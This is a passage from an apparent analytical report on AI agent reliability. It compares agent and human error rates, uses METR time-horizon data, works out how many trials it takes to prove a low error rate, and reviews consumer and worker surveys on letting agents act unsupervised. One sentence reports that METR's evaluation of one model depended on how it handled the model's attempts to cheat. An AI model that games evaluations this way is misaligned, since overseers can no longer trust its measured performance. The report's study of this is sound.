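However, failure rates may fall more slowly than horizons grow. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failure per minute to change as a task goes on, and found that this chance declined for every model. An agent whose failure rate declines this way does worse at short tasks than the half-life model predicts for the same 50% horizon. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. He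 put the curve's shape parameter at about 0.6 for most AI agents, where 1 would mean a constant rate.

With a parameter of 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts the failure rate on a short task by only about a third. The failure rate halves every 6.7 months (4/0.6), so the tenfold stricter demand adds about 22 months.

| Assumption | Time to halve the error rate | Delay from a tenfold stricter demand |
|---|---|---|
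| Horizon doubles every 4 months, constant failure rate | 4 months | 13 months |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months, Weibull parameter of 0.6 | 6.7 months | 22 months |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months, constant failure rate | 7 months | 23 months |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months, Weibull parameter of 0.6 | 11.7 months | 39 months |
| Reliability lags far behind horizons | 18 months | 5 years |

The last row is an illustration. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that better capability doesn't automatically bring better reliability, so a company shouldn't assume that its agent's error rate will fall as fast as horizons lengthen.

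The data don't show which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's type of curve for 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A curve that appears to show agents failing less as they go on could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate. If so, the average failure rate falls slowly because agents keep failing at the hard tasks, while the rate on an easy task may halve whenever the horizon doubles. A company might then be able to hand over its routine invoices after 13 months, even though the average across all its work takes 22 months to improve tenfold.

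Proving that an agent has reached the threshold could take longer than reaching it. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent, error-free trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. By the same formula, it needs almost 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01%, which would take two and a half years for a company with 1,000 expensive invoices a month. It would need even more trials if the invoices aren't independent, and those from one supplier tend to look alike. Lonkar also recommends testing again whenever the system changes, so if the developer replaces the model every few months, the company may never finish. Several companies could speed this up by pooling their results, provided their invoices are similar enough.

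### What the simple model omits

The thresholds are per invoice, so they don't account for volume. Because an agent is cheap, a company may give it much more work than it gave the clerk. If the agent does ten times as many tasks as the clerk at the same error rate, it makes ten times as many mistakes. The extra work may still be worth it, but the staff who correct the mistakes may not be able to keep up.

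*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, points out that agents can produce more work without adding to people's capacity to review it. It also argues that skimming becomes a rational choice for reviewers when the consequences of a missed error feel remote. If each mistake costs $50,000 and rushed reviewers catch 20% of errors instead of 80%, the error rate below which the company has a reason to stop reviewing rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, even though the agent has not improved. The company would usually do better to make review easier or send reviewers fewer invoices.

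The model also treats mistakes as independent. Under that assumption, a company that uses an agent to process 10,000 invoices a month, with a 1% error rate and a loss of $500 per mistake, loses about $50,000 every month. If all copies of the agent instead fail together and get every invoice wrong in one month out of a hundred, the average loss is the same, but the company loses nothing for 99 months and $5 million in the other. A small company might not survive that month. It has good reason to demand a lower error rate than the formula gives, or to have people handle some payments so that one fault cannot affect them all.

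Shared errors make it harder to replace human reviewers with more agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of agents that decides by majority vote, where each agent is ordinarily wrong 20% of the time. If the agents fail independently, the majority is wrong in about 2% of cases. If one case in ten contains a shared problem that raises every agent's error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in almost 12% of cases, and even a unanimous answer is wrong 10% of the time.

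There is evidence that runs of a single model tend to fail on the same tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs, in which a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Some of this agreement reflects differences in task difficulty. Whatever the cause, a second attempt by the same model is a weak check on the first, because it will often fail on the same invoices.

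Whether the company can undo a mistake matters just as much. If it normally recovers 90% of a wrong $50,000 payment, the mistake costs about $5,000, and the second threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, so the agent only has to match the clerk. Banks and software vendors could therefore make unsupervised work possible sooner by making payments easier to reverse, even if the agent doesn't improve. The average loss is a poor guide for mistakes that nobody can reverse and that could bankrupt the company. For those, the company should require a lower error rate than the formula gives, unless an insurer will take on the risk for an affordable premium.

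Finally, a company may have less recourse when an agent makes a mistake. It can question, retrain or dismiss the clerk, and its insurance may cover some of the losses he causes. Suppose it recovers half of a $50,000 loss caused by the clerk but none of one caused by the agent. Even with its lower running cost, the agent then needs an error rate below about 0.07% to be cheaper than the clerk, whose error rate is 0.1%. A company with no prejudice against machines would therefore require the agent to make about 30% fewer mistakes than the clerk before replacing him.

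## Comparing agents' errors with human errors on the same tasks

To apply thresholds like these, a company needs to know how often the agent and the company's clerks each make mistakes. The agent's developer may have test results, but many tests compare an agent only with other agents. If nobody has counted the clerks' mistakes either, the company can't tell whether it is asking the agent to match its staff or beat them.

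### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of an AI agent with a human clerk requires both to handle the same kinds of invoices. Companies often give software the routine ones and leave the rest to staff, which can make the worse performer look better. Suppose a clerk gets 0.5% of routine invoices and 5% of difficult ones wrong, and a fifth of his invoices are difficult. His overall error rate is 1.4%. An agent that handles only routine invoices and gets 1% of them wrong appears more accurate, although its error rate on routine invoices is twice his.

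The agent and the human also need the same time, information and tools. A clerk who can phone the supplier has an advantage over an agent that sees only the invoice. If the agent will run alongside software that blocks duplicate payments, the clerk should have that software during the test too.

Past payments are a poor answer key because they include the clerk's mistakes. A company might run the agent on last year's invoices and count every difference from what the clerk paid as an error. If the clerk got 1% of those payments wrong, an agent that got everything right would have a measured error rate of 1%, and the clerk would have a rate of zero. Published tests have similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues cite a check of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, that found errors such as wrong answers in the key in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks.

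A better test gives the same invoices to the clerk and the agent, and asks a third person, who doesn't know which answer came from the agent, to settle the cases where they differ. The test misses mistakes that both make in the same way, but these don't affect which of the two errs more often. If the clerk gets 1% wrong and the agent 0.5%, they will differ on about 15 invoices in every thousand, roughly ten because of the clerk's mistakes and five because of the agent's. A difference that small could easily be luck, so the company would need about 5,000 invoices for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and about 50,000 if both error rates were ten times lower.

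When some mistakes are much worse than others, a comparison should account for their severity as well as their number. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a submission zero on its main measure for any material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues instead give low, medium and high-severity violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. That range is too narrow for payments, where one mistake can cost a thousand times as much as another, so a company would do better to measure severity by the money lost.

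It also matters whether anyone catches the mistake. Suppose the clerk makes ten errors, mostly mistyped account numbers, and the bank rejects eight of them. The agent makes five, but each sends a plausible but wrong amount to a real supplier, and all five go through. The agent has half the clerk's error rate but causes two and a half times as many wrong payments.

### How agents compare with earlier agents

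Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in much more detail than most tests do. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. One was a 165-task subset of GAIA, which requires an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask for refunds, cancellations and booking changes. The researchers used only its 26 airline tasks without known errors. Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats, and they asked the agents after they finished how confident they were.

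With five attempts, their measure of outcome consistency can take only three values on a task. An agent scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, because (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. So a single unlucky attempt removes almost two-thirds of the score for that task. Luck can also raise the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of zero but would average 0.2, because on some tasks at least four of its five attempts will have the same result by chance.

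Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Even the newest agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

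Confidence estimates improved more. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. However, a company that wants to send doubtful invoices to a person needs the agent to report lower confidence on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every invoice and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which invoices to check. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

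The newest models also broke the rules of their task much less often. The overall reliability score doesn't include this improvement, because Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately to keep rare disasters from being lost in an average. The flat trend therefore understates progress for a company that cares mostly about unauthorised actions. The results are less encouraging for a company that wants its invoices paid correctly, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

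The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do and that a different agent set-up could give different results. The AI model they used to judge safety violations may make mistakes, and they describe their choice of metrics as subjective. They turned off the models' adjustable randomness where they could, and warn that this may overstate reliability when some randomness improves accuracy.

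The study has no human baseline, because nobody tested customer-service staff on its 26 airline tasks. Staff also give different answers on different days, and they may respond differently when a customer rephrases a request. Their consistency would be hard to measure, because a person remembers the first attempt when making the second. Low consistency is a reason to be careful with agents, but this evidence doesn't show whether agents are less consistent than the people they would replace.

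### What time horizons leave out about people

METR's time horizons are only a partial comparison with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and uses their times to estimate how long each task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, this estimate averages only the successful attempts. The calculation therefore leaves out human failures on those tasks, even though an agent's failures lower its horizon.

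An agent that completes half of its attempts at two-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, regardless of how often professionals fail at the same tasks. If professionals complete all of theirs, the agent is far less reliable than they are, but if they also fail half the time, it has matched them. A company can use the horizon to judge how difficult a task the agent can handle, and it still needs the human failure rate to compare the agent with its staff.

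The test conditions also differ from those of office work. METR gives the professionals the same instructions and tools as the agents, which makes the comparison fair, but asks them to finish tasks as quickly as possible on projects they have never seen. METR expects that someone who already knew the project would be faster. That person would probably also make fewer mistakes.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's sample of people is small and biased and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself says that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, which is one of the ways it lists that they differ from real work. This matters for reliability because an agent that breaks a program can often notice, fix it and run it again, whereas an agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back.

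METR reports both 50% and 80% horizons, and the ratio between them shows how much shorter tasks must be before the agent becomes more dependable. The half-life model in the previous section predicts a ratio of 0.32. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts 0.15. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's estimates from February 2026:

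| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

All four ratios are below 0.32, so assuming a constant failure rate overstates agents' reliability on short tasks relative to METR's findings. That assumption would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR estimated 25. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost fifteenfold, but the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. A buyer who demands reliability would therefore gain much less from this progress than the growth in the 50% horizon suggests.

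The apparent fall in the ratio may not be real, though. METR changed its set of tasks between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it also fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stayed at 63 minutes, the ratio could be between 0.02 and 0.2. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses.

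These ratios are unstable, as the next model shows. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts its 50% horizon at up to 16 hours. Those figures would bring the ratio back to 0.25, or lower if the model's true 50% horizon is longer than METR's tasks can measure.

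Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon from a few minutes to nearly 30 minutes, and the 80% horizons of the first three models in the table are all in this range. Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal amounts of progress, which is another reason to treat the delays calculated earlier as rough.

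Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, since those two resemble each other. That is a reasonable guess about the speed of progress, but a company deciding whether to drop its reviewer needs the current error rate, which the trend doesn't provide.

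METR's repeated runs are more useful for this decision. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could recognise these groups in advance, it could give the first to the agent and keep the second for its staff. But METR runs each task only about six times, and an agent with a 5% chance of failing would still pass all six attempts 74% of the time, so a perfect record on a task doesn't establish an error rate as low as one in a thousand.

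Later measurements have not settled the matter. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and wrote that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

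### Agents and professionals on the same work

Some of those new tasks do compare models with people. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than humans. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The second result is harder to interpret without knowing how many of their own first ideas the staff would have judged useful.

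Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the grading rubric. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors and four other models, and again none met the employee standard.

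This is better evidence about office work than a benchmark of coding puzzles, but it doesn't give an error rate for agents or humans. An agent that scores 65% on a rubric hasn't necessarily failed 35% of its tasks, because it can earn partial credit on all of them. The standard expected of staff may also be higher than the standard of their usual work. If their first drafts averaged 85%, the models would be 20 points behind, and requiring agents to score 100% would be a superhuman demand.

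METR compared what humans and agents have to spend to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since 2024. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work. Counting only the successful ideas would have made people look much more efficient than they are.

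METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each per run. The best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Agents were cheaper than humans only for small budgets, at most $3,300. The human figure rests on two people's recollections, which are weak evidence, and METR calls it very uncertain. The method is still fairer than most because it includes the money both humans and agents spend on failed attempts. But it suits work in which a failed attempt only wastes effort, and would miss most of the harm from a wrong payment.

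Naam avoids the artificiality of tests by using data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their own staff gave to AI. The models reached 80% success only for tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled outsiders, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

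Naam's OpenAI figure also includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The right size for that adjustment depends on how people would have done, since a human assistant given the same unclear request might have failed too. If OpenAI gave a sample of the requests to human researchers, it could measure how many of the failures were the agent's fault.

Other recent results for professional work compare models only with each other. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's GDPval v2, which covers projects in consulting, finance and design. A buyer can't tell from that gain whether either model is better than a consultant.

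On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says the same model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. This measure is stricter than average success and more useful to a buyer judging reliability. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always passed or always failed a given question, and about 91% if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Having human analysts attempt the same questions five times would show whether 62.5% is poor or impressive.

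None of these results gives error rates for both the agent and people doing the same work, as the Danish hospital had for its knee algorithm and its human readers. On some kinds of office work, an agent could already make fewer errors than people but more than a stricter standard allows, and nobody would have the figures to show it.

### How many trials it takes to prove a low error rate

A company that measures its own agent soon finds that low error rates are hard to prove. Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, independently of one another. The chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below *p*, the company needs a run of correct invoices so long that an agent with error rate *p* would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

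(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the required number of trials is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It explains Lonkar's figure of about 3,000 error-free trials for an error rate of 0.1%, and the 30,000 for 0.01%. By the same rule, even a perfect result on all 130 attempts at the 26 airline tasks could have shown only that the error rate was below 2.3%. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less evidence than separate tasks do.

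The rule gives the number of clean trials that count as proof. It doesn't guarantee that a good agent will pass. These are the chances that an agent gets through 3,000 invoices without a mistake, when the clerk's error rate is 0.1%:

| Agent's true error rate | Compared with the clerk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Equal | 5% |
| 0.05% | Twice as good | 22% |
| 0.01% | Ten times as good | 74% |
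| 0.0035% | About 28 times as good | 90% |

A demand for proof that the agent is no worse than the clerk can work as a superhuman reliability demand, even if everyone involved would be happy with an agent that matched him. An agent exactly as good as the clerk would, like the clerk himself, have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and one ten times as good would fail about a quarter of the time.

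A larger test that allows a few mistakes is less likely to fail a good agent. If the company runs about 19,500 invoices and accepts up to 12 mistakes, it can still be 95% confident that the error rate of an agent that passes is below 0.1%, and an agent with half the clerk's error rate passes about 80% of the time. At 1,000 invoices a month, the test takes about 19 months, and the company must check the invoices carefully throughout to find the mistakes.

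Testing the agent on old invoices can shorten the wait, because it can process several years' worth much faster than new ones arrive. The company would need reliable answers for those invoices, so it would have to recheck cases where the agent disagrees with what the clerk paid. It would also have to keep the agent from looking up those past payments. Old invoices can't be used to test what happens when a supplier replies to the agent's question or a fraudster adapts to the new system.

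Invoices that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the invoices come in groups of 30 from the same supplier, and mistakes within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9. 30,000 invoices processed without a mistake then count as about 7,700, which shows an error rate below 0.04% instead of 0.01%.

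Lonkar's advice to test again after every change limits how low an error rate a company can prove. If a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and its supplier replaces the model every six months, it collects at most 6,000 live trials of each version. However good the agent is, the company can't use those trials to show an error rate below about 0.05%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for retests only of the parts that a change affects. This would save a lot of work after a minor change to one tool, but less after a change of model, which could affect any part of the agent's behaviour.

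To pool their results, companies would need to record how much work their agents do as well as how often the agents fail. Pan and colleagues point out that developers and users of AI rarely record the amount of work, so failure counts can't be converted into failure rates. For example, ten published accounts of agents that deleted files might come from a thousand tasks or from a billion.

A company can also reduce the testing it needs by adding a separate check. To get wrong payments below one in ten thousand, it could show that the agent errs on fewer than one in a thousand invoices and that the check catches at least nine in ten of those mistakes. Showing the agent's error rate takes 3,000 invoices processed without an error. To test the check, the company can plant mistakes, and if the check catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 90%. Together,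 these tests take about a tenth of the work of proving the one-in-ten-thousand rate for the agent alone. But the planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the agent makes, and the check must not tend to fail on the same invoices as the agent. Because runs of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, a second copy of the agent would be a poor choice for the check, even if it caught every planted mistake.

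## What consumers and workers will let agents do unsupervised

Most people who decide whether an agent may act alone have no trial results to go by. Pollsters have mainly asked them about shopping. In 2026 surveys, the share willing to let an agent buy without approval ranged from 9% to 69%, and much of that difference comes from how the questions were worded.

### How 9% and 69% can both be right

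The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed US consumers in January. The consulting firm Accenture polled people in 16 countries the same month, and *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh et al., 2026) reports the results. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) gives figures from a US poll that the research company Ipsos ran in February. ConsumerAffairs covered a US poll for the marketing agency Croud.

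| Source | Respondents | What they would let an agent do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 in 16 countries | Start and complete purchases by itself, within set limits | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 in the US | Make the purchase decision | At most 11% for any type of product |
| Wilson | 1,500 in the US | Buy with full autonomy | 15% |
| ConsumerAffairs | Over 2,000 in the US | Buy something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

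A shopper might let an agent reorder detergent for up to $25 but want to approve everything else. Croud would count her in its 69%, because she would let the agent buy something. Ipsos would leave her out of its 15%, because her permission depends on the product and the price. She probably wouldn't be in Accenture's 9% either, because those respondents would let an agent decide what to buy and when. Accenture's example is an agent that takes over the grocery shopping on a budget of $200 a week.

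In the Ipsos poll, 15% of respondents would give an agent full autonomy, and another 557 people would let it buy depending on the product or cost. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* puts the whole sample at 1,500, so the 557 are about 37% of it. Roughly half of the respondents would therefore let an agent make at least some purchases. The gap between full and partial acceptance is even wider in a survey by the email company Omnisend, which Practical Ecommerce also covers. Only 8% of its 1,072 US respondents were fully comfortable with AI completing purchases, but just 20% were not comfortable at all.

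Answers also depend on who chooses the product. In another Ipsos survey, of 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools, 33% had let AI buy items automatically or would consider it. The share was 54% for AI that watches prices and buys when they drop. In Canada, the shares were 16% and 48%. Neither kind of purchase needs the shopper's approval at the time, but a shopper who sets a price alert has usually already picked the item. Wilson reports that 62% of US respondents wanted AI to stick to brands they already bought or a list they had provided, while 24% would let it pick whatever it thought best.

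Spending caps make an even bigger difference. YouGov worked with an insights director at Visa on a survey of 1,000 Americans, 42% of whom were at least somewhat likely to let AI buy things for them. YouGov then asked this group how much an agent could spend without authorisation. eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* adds that 28% of them would want to approve any amount. If the other 58% of Americans would allow nothing, the answers work out as follows:

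| What the agent may do | Share of likely users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Buy things at all | 100% | 42% |
| Spend something without approval | 72% | 30% |
| Spend more than $25 without approval | 52% | 22% |
| Spend more than $100 without approval | 19% | 8% |

The figures in one survey thus range from 42% to 8%, depending on how much freedom the agent gets. The lowest is close to Accenture's and Gartner's figures.

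Consumers are only slightly more open to autonomous purchasing when the purchase is routine. In Accenture's survey, 12.5% of respondents were open to fully autonomous purchasing of recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, compared with 8.6% for groceries and household goods and 7.0% for hotels and flights. McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* found that 47% of European consumers were uncomfortable letting AI manage even recurring purchases.

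Croud's 69% is high even for a lenient question, so wording doesn't fully explain it. By the same "any purchase" standard, the figure is about 52% in the Ipsos poll and about 30% in the YouGov survey. In another Visa survey, covered by Chain Store Age, six in ten consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval, which leaves about 40% who might. ConsumerAffairs points out that Croud announced the result itself, without detailed field dates or a margin of error.

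### Who ran the surveys, and whom they asked

Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that advise retailers or sell them services. Accenture, for example, sells help with AI agents. It would have more reason to exaggerate demand than to understate it, which makes its low figure of 9% more credible. Its report gives more prominence to the finding that 74% of consumers would sooner rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. But this only compares the agent with a friend, and someone who would never let a friend buy shoes for them could still prefer the agent.

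Survey questions that include conditions can also overstate people's willingness to use agents. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) reports that most consumers would let agents buy for them if the right guardrails were in place, but fewer than four in ten would give an agent access to their saved payment details. Respondents can imagine whatever guardrails would satisfy them, but sharing payment details is a specific step.

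The choice of countries is a bigger problem than sample size. If Gartner's 322 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error on its 11% would be about 3.4 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 58 points. But in the Ipsos survey of 15 countries, openness to automatic purchasing ranged from 16% in Japan and Canada to 66% in China. An average over many countries depends heavily on which ones it includes, and Accenture's 9% is not an estimate for Americans.

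The same Ipsos survey found that 9% of respondents had already used AI to buy items automatically. This matches Accenture's figure only by coincidence, since Accenture counted people who were open to autonomous purchasing, whether or not they had tried it. Some Ipsos respondents may have counted subscriptions or automatic reorders, which need no agent, in which case both surveys could be right.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February with a nationally representative panel and a margin of error of 1.6 points. About half of Americans used chatbots. Some 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

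These attitudes don't necessarily predict what people will let agents do. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them and society, but in the Ipsos poll, 27% of Gen Z said they would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers.

Pew's published questions do not cover agents acting without approval, or how many mistakes people would accept. When the researchers asked what type of AI first came to mind, fewer than one in 200 people named agents, while 29% named chatbots. Many respondents in the shopping surveys may therefore have hardly thought about agents before giving an opinion on them.

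### Preferences across 45 everyday tasks

General-purpose agents can do much more than shop. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel and cancelling subscriptions to reviewing job applicants and checking medical symptoms. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

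In 15% of ratings, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. People chose full automation in 25% of ratings for communication and 21% for travel, but in only about 10% for both physical and mental health. For personal finance, they chose both full automation (17%) and no automation (19%) more often than average.

The question assumes that the AI could do the task, so inability can't be the whole reason so few people wanted to hand it all over. However, an AI that "could do this task" might still make mistakes, and some respondents may have been thinking of those.

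Wheeler and colleagues then estimated which factors went with a wish for more automation when they held the others constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), each additional point of trust went with 0.47 more automation. People also wanted more automation if they:

- wanted AI to take the lead when it works with a human
- had already used AI for that task
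- expected to save money

They wanted less if they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling.

People can trust a human completely with a task and still want to do it themselves, so a better reputation might increase delegation to agents only slightly. Respondents gave AI agents an average of 3.02 out of 5 for trust and human workers 3.41. If more trust caused more delegation at the estimated rate, closing that gap would raise the average desire for automation by only about 0.18 points, from 2.06 to 2.25. The difference between travel and mental health is almost five times as large.

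It is unclear, though, whether trust makes people more willing to delegate. Respondents answered both questions in the same sitting, and someone who likes the idea of delegating a task may report more trust for that reason. Trust also covers more than accuracy, because people may doubt an agent's loyalty as well as its competence.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They call the typical answer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while a person keeps control of the important decisions. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The payment software that prepares transfers and waits for someone to release them works similarly.

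The evidence that most people want this is weaker than the label suggests. About 48% of the 2,156 usable answers were requests for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, 66% were requests for help or advice, and 26% were both. Only 9% included an explicit right to review, approve or override. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted, since the question didn't mention approval. A single researcher coded the answers, and someone who wrote only "book the flight" may or may not have wanted a final check.

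The public as a whole would probably delegate less than this sample did, because all participants had used AI before and 62% viewed it positively.

### What workers want

Workers may judge agents differently from shoppers, because an agent's mistakes can harm an employer or client and its successes can threaten jobs. The largest audit of workers' preferences, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford, 2025), covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

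If the experts were right, the technology could already manage with less human involvement than the workers wanted, so better reliability alone would not close that gap. But workers may also know about exceptions and consequences that outside experts miss. For example, a clerk might know that one supplier changes bank accounts every spring, while an expert who considers invoice matching a solved problem might not. The audit doesn't show which explanation matters more, and it dates from 2025, when agents were much less capable.

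Newer evidence about work is limited. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted an AI to do the entire task in 11% of ratings for workplace tasks, below the average of 15% for all areas. The five workplace tasks included preparing expense claims, which is close to paying invoices, but also applying for jobs and writing performance reviews. The respondents didn't necessarily do any of these tasks for a living. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work, which shows that workers accept help but not that they would let an agent finish the job alone.

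*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, a small survey by Besanson and Todeschini, compared the standards people apply to AI tools at work and in their personal lives. It recruited 300 people in four English-speaking countries in September 2024, of whom 170 answered both questions about accuracy. For work, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important, compared with 8.8% for personal life. The shares who called it at least very important were 67% and 33%.

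The direction of this difference is fairly convincing because the same people answered both questions. Twenty-nine respondents called accuracy extremely important only at work, and three only in personal life. The size of the difference is less certain with so few people, and agents have improved a lot since 2024. The researchers also left "accuracy" undefined. People may have thought of different tasks in the two settings, such as a client report at work and a film recommendation at home, so the gap could reflect how serious a mistake would be more than the workplace.

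If the difference still holds, the consumer surveys probably overstate how readily people would let an agent act alone at work. Someone who would let an agent spend $25 of her own money on detergent may not let it spend $25 of her employer's, because she would have to explain any mistake to someone else.

### Reasons that better reliability would not remove

Some reluctance to let AI assistants make purchases comes from their errors, since people who often have to correct an assistant have good reason not to trust it with their payment card. In a separate Gartner survey of 846 US consumers, 54% of those who had used AI on a recent shopping trip said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. In the Omnisend survey, 56% always or usually checked AI recommendations before buying.

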